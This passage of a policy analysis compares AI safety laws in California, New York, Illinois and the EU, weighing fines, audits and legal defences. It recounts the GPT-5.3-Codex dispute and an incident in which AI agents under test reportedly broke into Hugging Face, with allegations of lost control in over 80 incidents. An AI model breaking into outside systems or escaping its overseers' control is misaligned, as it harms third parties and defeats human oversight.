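New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles SB 53 but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a higher maximum fine for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit from 2028. California has since passed two laws about auditors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

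The EU's AI Act instead gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a direct duty to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whatever their own frameworks contain. The Code of Practice of July 2025 offers them one way to show compliance. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office and follow it. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

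The table groups the main provisions by enforcement feature. Illinois appears only for its audits, the main feature it adds.

| Feature | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Duty to follow a framework | California and New York: the company's own framework. EU: the company's own framework if it signed the Code, plus the direct duty to reduce risks |
| Incident reports | California: 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life. New York: 72 hours. EU Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
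| Outside checks | Illinois: annual audit from 2028. California: SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors, but SB 53 does not make developers hire one. EU Code: outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Enforcer | California and New York: the state attorney general. EU: the European Commission |
| Maximum fine | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million for later violations. EU: 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
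| Power over the model | EU: the Commission can restrict or recall it. California's SB 53: none |
| Private lawsuits | California's SB 53: whistleblowers only. New York: none for breaches of safety duties |

The state laws could also lose force without being repealed. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Congress could pass such a law. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that discourages states from regulating AI, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

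### What the fines amount to

OpenAI said that its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, which is about $38,000 a minute. At that rate, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million penalty for a repeated violation equals about 79 minutes. An EU fine of 3 per cent of $20 billion would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

The EU figure is only a rough guide, because 3 per cent is the maximum and the Commission would apply it to turnover from the previous financial year, which is lower than the annualised figure for a company growing this fast. The maximum EU fine rises with OpenAI's turnover, however, whereas California's is fixed and so matters less to the company each year as it grows.

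To deter a company that could gain $50 million by skipping a round of tests, the state would have to prove more than 50 separate violations and win the maximum fine for each. It is unclear how a court would count violations, because SB 53 does not specify whether leaving out a promised safeguard for 30 days is one violation or 30. Even 30 maximum fines would cost OpenAI about 13 hours of revenue.

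A case could also hurt a company beyond the penalty, because the attorney general could obtain internal documents and a court might publicly find that the company had broken its own safety rules. Customers and investors may care far more about that than about a $1 million penalty. SB 53 therefore relies heavily on reputation, as voluntary frameworks do, but it also lets the attorney general investigate and a court rule on violations.

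### Rewarding companies with a legal defence

Some laws reward companies for following a voluntary standard instead of punishing them for breaking one. A 2018 Ohio law gives a business a defence when customers sue it over a data breach, if it maintained and followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised standard. Many of these standards come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The law does not require any business to have such a programme.

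A company's incentive to buy a programme that provides a legal defence depends on how much liability it would otherwise face. If a company has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing a $100 million lawsuit over a breach, its expected loss is $2 million a year, so a programme that costs $1 million and provides a complete defence is worth buying. If the chance is only 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is $500,000, and a company that thought only about lawsuits would not buy the programme.

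A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 bans developing or using AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing. It also has a defence if it finds the violation in an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on managing the risks of generative AI, or with a similar framework. Like the EPA's Audit Policy, these defences make it less risky for companies to look for their own violations.

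An early version of California's SB 813 went further and would have let developers certified by a state-approved private body use the certificate as a defence against claims for injury or damage. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but a certifier's mistake could have left victims without compensation. If developers could choose among competing certifiers, they might also favour the most lenient, as the Gujarat plants did with their auditors.

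The EU offers a smaller reward for following its Code of Practice. A company that follows the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission can take the company's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Following the code does not protect the company from claims by people its models harm.

A defence of this kind would add little to SB 53, since members of the public cannot sue under that law. It would matter more in ordinary negligence cases, where a court decides whether the developer took reasonable care. Lawmakers would have to choose which standards qualify, because a defence that accepted any framework a company wrote for itself would reward companies that comply only on paper.

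### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had noticed xAI's missed deadline, alleged that the framework required safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI did not appear to have applied them. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

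OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

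Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

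The good-faith exception in SB 53 would only partly help OpenAI. It applies to statements, so it could excuse OpenAI for wrongly claiming compliance because of an honest misreading. The clause that penalizes a company for failing to follow its framework has no such exception, although a court could treat an honest mistake as less severe and reduce the fine.

The timing of OpenAI's clarification is also a problem. OpenAI settled the meaning of an unclear rule in the same document that announced the release, so it was judging its own compliance. Under SB 53, it could have amended the framework before the release and explained why. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies, which may choose and change their own plans but may not break them or lie about them.

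California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public case over GPT-5.3-Codex had followed by early December 2026. Officials may have accepted OpenAI's reading, may still be investigating, or may have thought a case was not worth bringing. The dispute therefore gives other developers little guidance on who decides what an unclear framework means.

### The Hugging Face incident

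In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the kind of failure that people expected an AI safety law to cover. The break-in fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which relays reporting by Politico. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily.

The definitions in SB 53 make this understandable. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out two of the four kinds of reportable incident. The damage was apparently far below $1 billion, which rules out a third. The fourth, deception by a model, is the closest fit, but it requires the deception to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and companies could dispute that well past the 15-day reporting deadline. The duty to publish a report on a new model did not apply either, because it begins when a developer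 deploys the model.

SB 53 can reach internal testing through a developer's own framework, which has to cover the risks of using models inside the company. A developer that broke its published rules for such use could face a penalty, depending on what it had committed to. The rules that apply regardless of what a framework says are mainly about releases and severe harm.

On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive called for a legal duty to disclose such intrusions. The same day, 15 state attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records and protect any staff who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced cyberattacks until it could show that it could run them safely.

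The letter did not rely on any law about AI frameworks, and it could not by itself force OpenAI to stop. But it put the company on notice that destroying evidence could bring sanctions if a lawsuit followed. The signatories came from states including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, but California's attorney general did not sign.

Later in August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion would have qualified, but an attack confined to OpenAI's own systems would not have, even if it had exposed the same weakness. OpenAI separately proposed stronger protections for developers' internal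 security.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Its change of position may be sincere, since the incident showed that an unreleased model can do damage. It may also reflect self-interest, because a company that had already disclosed its incident would lose little from a rule requiring competitors to disclose theirs. OpenAI made the request shortly before the legislative session ended on 31 August, and in November the state was still only proposing to widen incident reporting.

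### California sues under older laws

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. He had opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, when his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). The lawsuit is the most important enforcement action so far against a frontier developer over safety, but its caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53.

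In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about how it monitored them, and failed to follow its own internal policies. The last allegation is close to the conduct that SB 53 punishes, but the state presents it as part of a wider pattern of deception.

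Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the two figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of about a third of them. An official with the power to demand answers learned more than the company had disclosed. Even so, Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by supplying mostly public material and redacted messages.

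None of these claims has been proved in court. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

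The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53's penalty clause provides for neither. The state also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. But courts can count violations of the Unfair Competition Law in ways that produce much larger totals. If a misleading promise to each of 100,000 customers counted as a separate violation by both defendants, the total would be $500 million. In a 2022 case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court counted misleading communications this way and approved penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson.

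The Unfair Competition Law also lets private plaintiffs seek court orders, though not these penalties. Four non-profits used it in November to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies are developing systems they know they cannot reliably control. The plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can do this by proving it diverted resources to counter the practice it is suing over, but the companies will probably dispute that these plaintiffs meet the requirement.

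These cases give lawyers a way around the narrow definitions in SB 53, but their outcomes are harder to predict. A developer can read SB 53 and know when a report is due, but cannot easily tell in advance which test a judge would consider unfair or a public nuisance, and an appeals court may take years to decide.

### California's proposals of November 2026

Two days after Bonta sued, Newsom released recommendations for a much stronger law. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared them with advice from outside experts. The table compares the proposals with SB 53, based on CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

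| Matter | SB 53 | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each company's own framework | Minimum standards set by the state |
| Outside testing | Not required | Required throughout development, by licensed organisations |
| Critical incident reports | Usually within 15 days | Within 48 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who manage critical risks | Also contractors and former employees |
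| Emergency powers | None | State can order an immediate shutdown |

The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that was not independent or competent enough, and auditors would give regulators unredacted findings. The experts also suggest that officials consider assigning auditors to companies, which would bring the system closer to the one tested in Gujarat. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI labs so that the labs keep working with them.

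A shutdown order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. It would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. Developers would have to show beforehand that they could shut their models down if ordered to.

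The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to this work. These rules would apply before a model reached any customer, so they would address the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed.

None of these proposals is law yet. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to act quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a non-profit that works on frontier AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers rather than wait. Legislators may well weaken the proposals, as they did when SB 53 replaced SB 1047.

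### Whether penalties reward vague frameworks

If the state fines companies for breaking their own promises, a cautious lawyer will advise them to promise less. A developer that writes "we will test every model for 20 hours before release" violates its framework if it stops after 19, but it would be hard to penalize if it had written "we may conduct appropriate tests". The law would then punish the more careful company and encourage others to copy xAI, whose 2025 framework listed procedures it "may utilize".

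Suppose one company's framework contains 20 promises that an outsider can check, each with a 5 per cent chance of being broken in a year, and another company's vaguer framework contains only two. The first company can expect to break one promise a year, and the second can expect to break one every ten years. If the state punished half of all breaches with the maximum fine under SB 53, the first company would pay an average of $500,000 a year and the second $50,000. That difference is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so the fines alone give it little reason to be vague. Fear of a public court finding may give it more. If lawmakers raised the fines to EU levels and changed nothing else, vagueness would save companies much more money.

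Some evidence suggests that companies separate what they promise the state from what they promise the public. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This separation lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a fine for missing them, but it also lets the company limit the document the state can enforce to the promises that are easiest to keep.

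Defenders of this approach can reply that SB 53 does not depend entirely on the framework. Even if a company's framework is loosely worded, the company must publish its risk assessments by the day of release and report critical incidents on time. The ban on misleading statements also covers what the company says about catastrophic risk outside the framework, so a developer with a vague framework would still break the law if it claimed to have run a test it had skipped.

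Publication also puts pressure on companies whose frameworks are vague. Researchers such as Stelling and colleagues can compare and rank frameworks, and anyone can see when a company replaces "will" with "may", because the company has to publish the new version and defend the change. This pressure is limited, however. Most of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated in 2025 were already public and still vague, and a company can justify weakening its commitments by pointing to its competitors.

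A rule for interpreting unclear promises would help with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. Judges often read an unclear contract clause against the party that wrote it, but they tend to read unclear laws that impose penalties in favour of the accused. Lawmakers could specify that an unclear promise in a framework takes its strictest reasonable meaning unless the company clarified it before the relevant release. Vague wording would then carry a legal risk, although a company could still avoid that risk by not making the promise.

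If a company never promises a safety measure, only a minimum standard set by someone else can require it. The EU already has such a standard in its direct duty to reduce systemic risks, and California's November proposals would create another. Officials setting a minimum have to decide what is safe enough while the technology is changing, which is the difficulty that led lawmakers to rely on companies' own frameworks. Officials could start with provisions that at least one developer has already adopted. Stelling and colleagues' comparison showed that even this minimum would require most companies to do more than they have committed to in writing.
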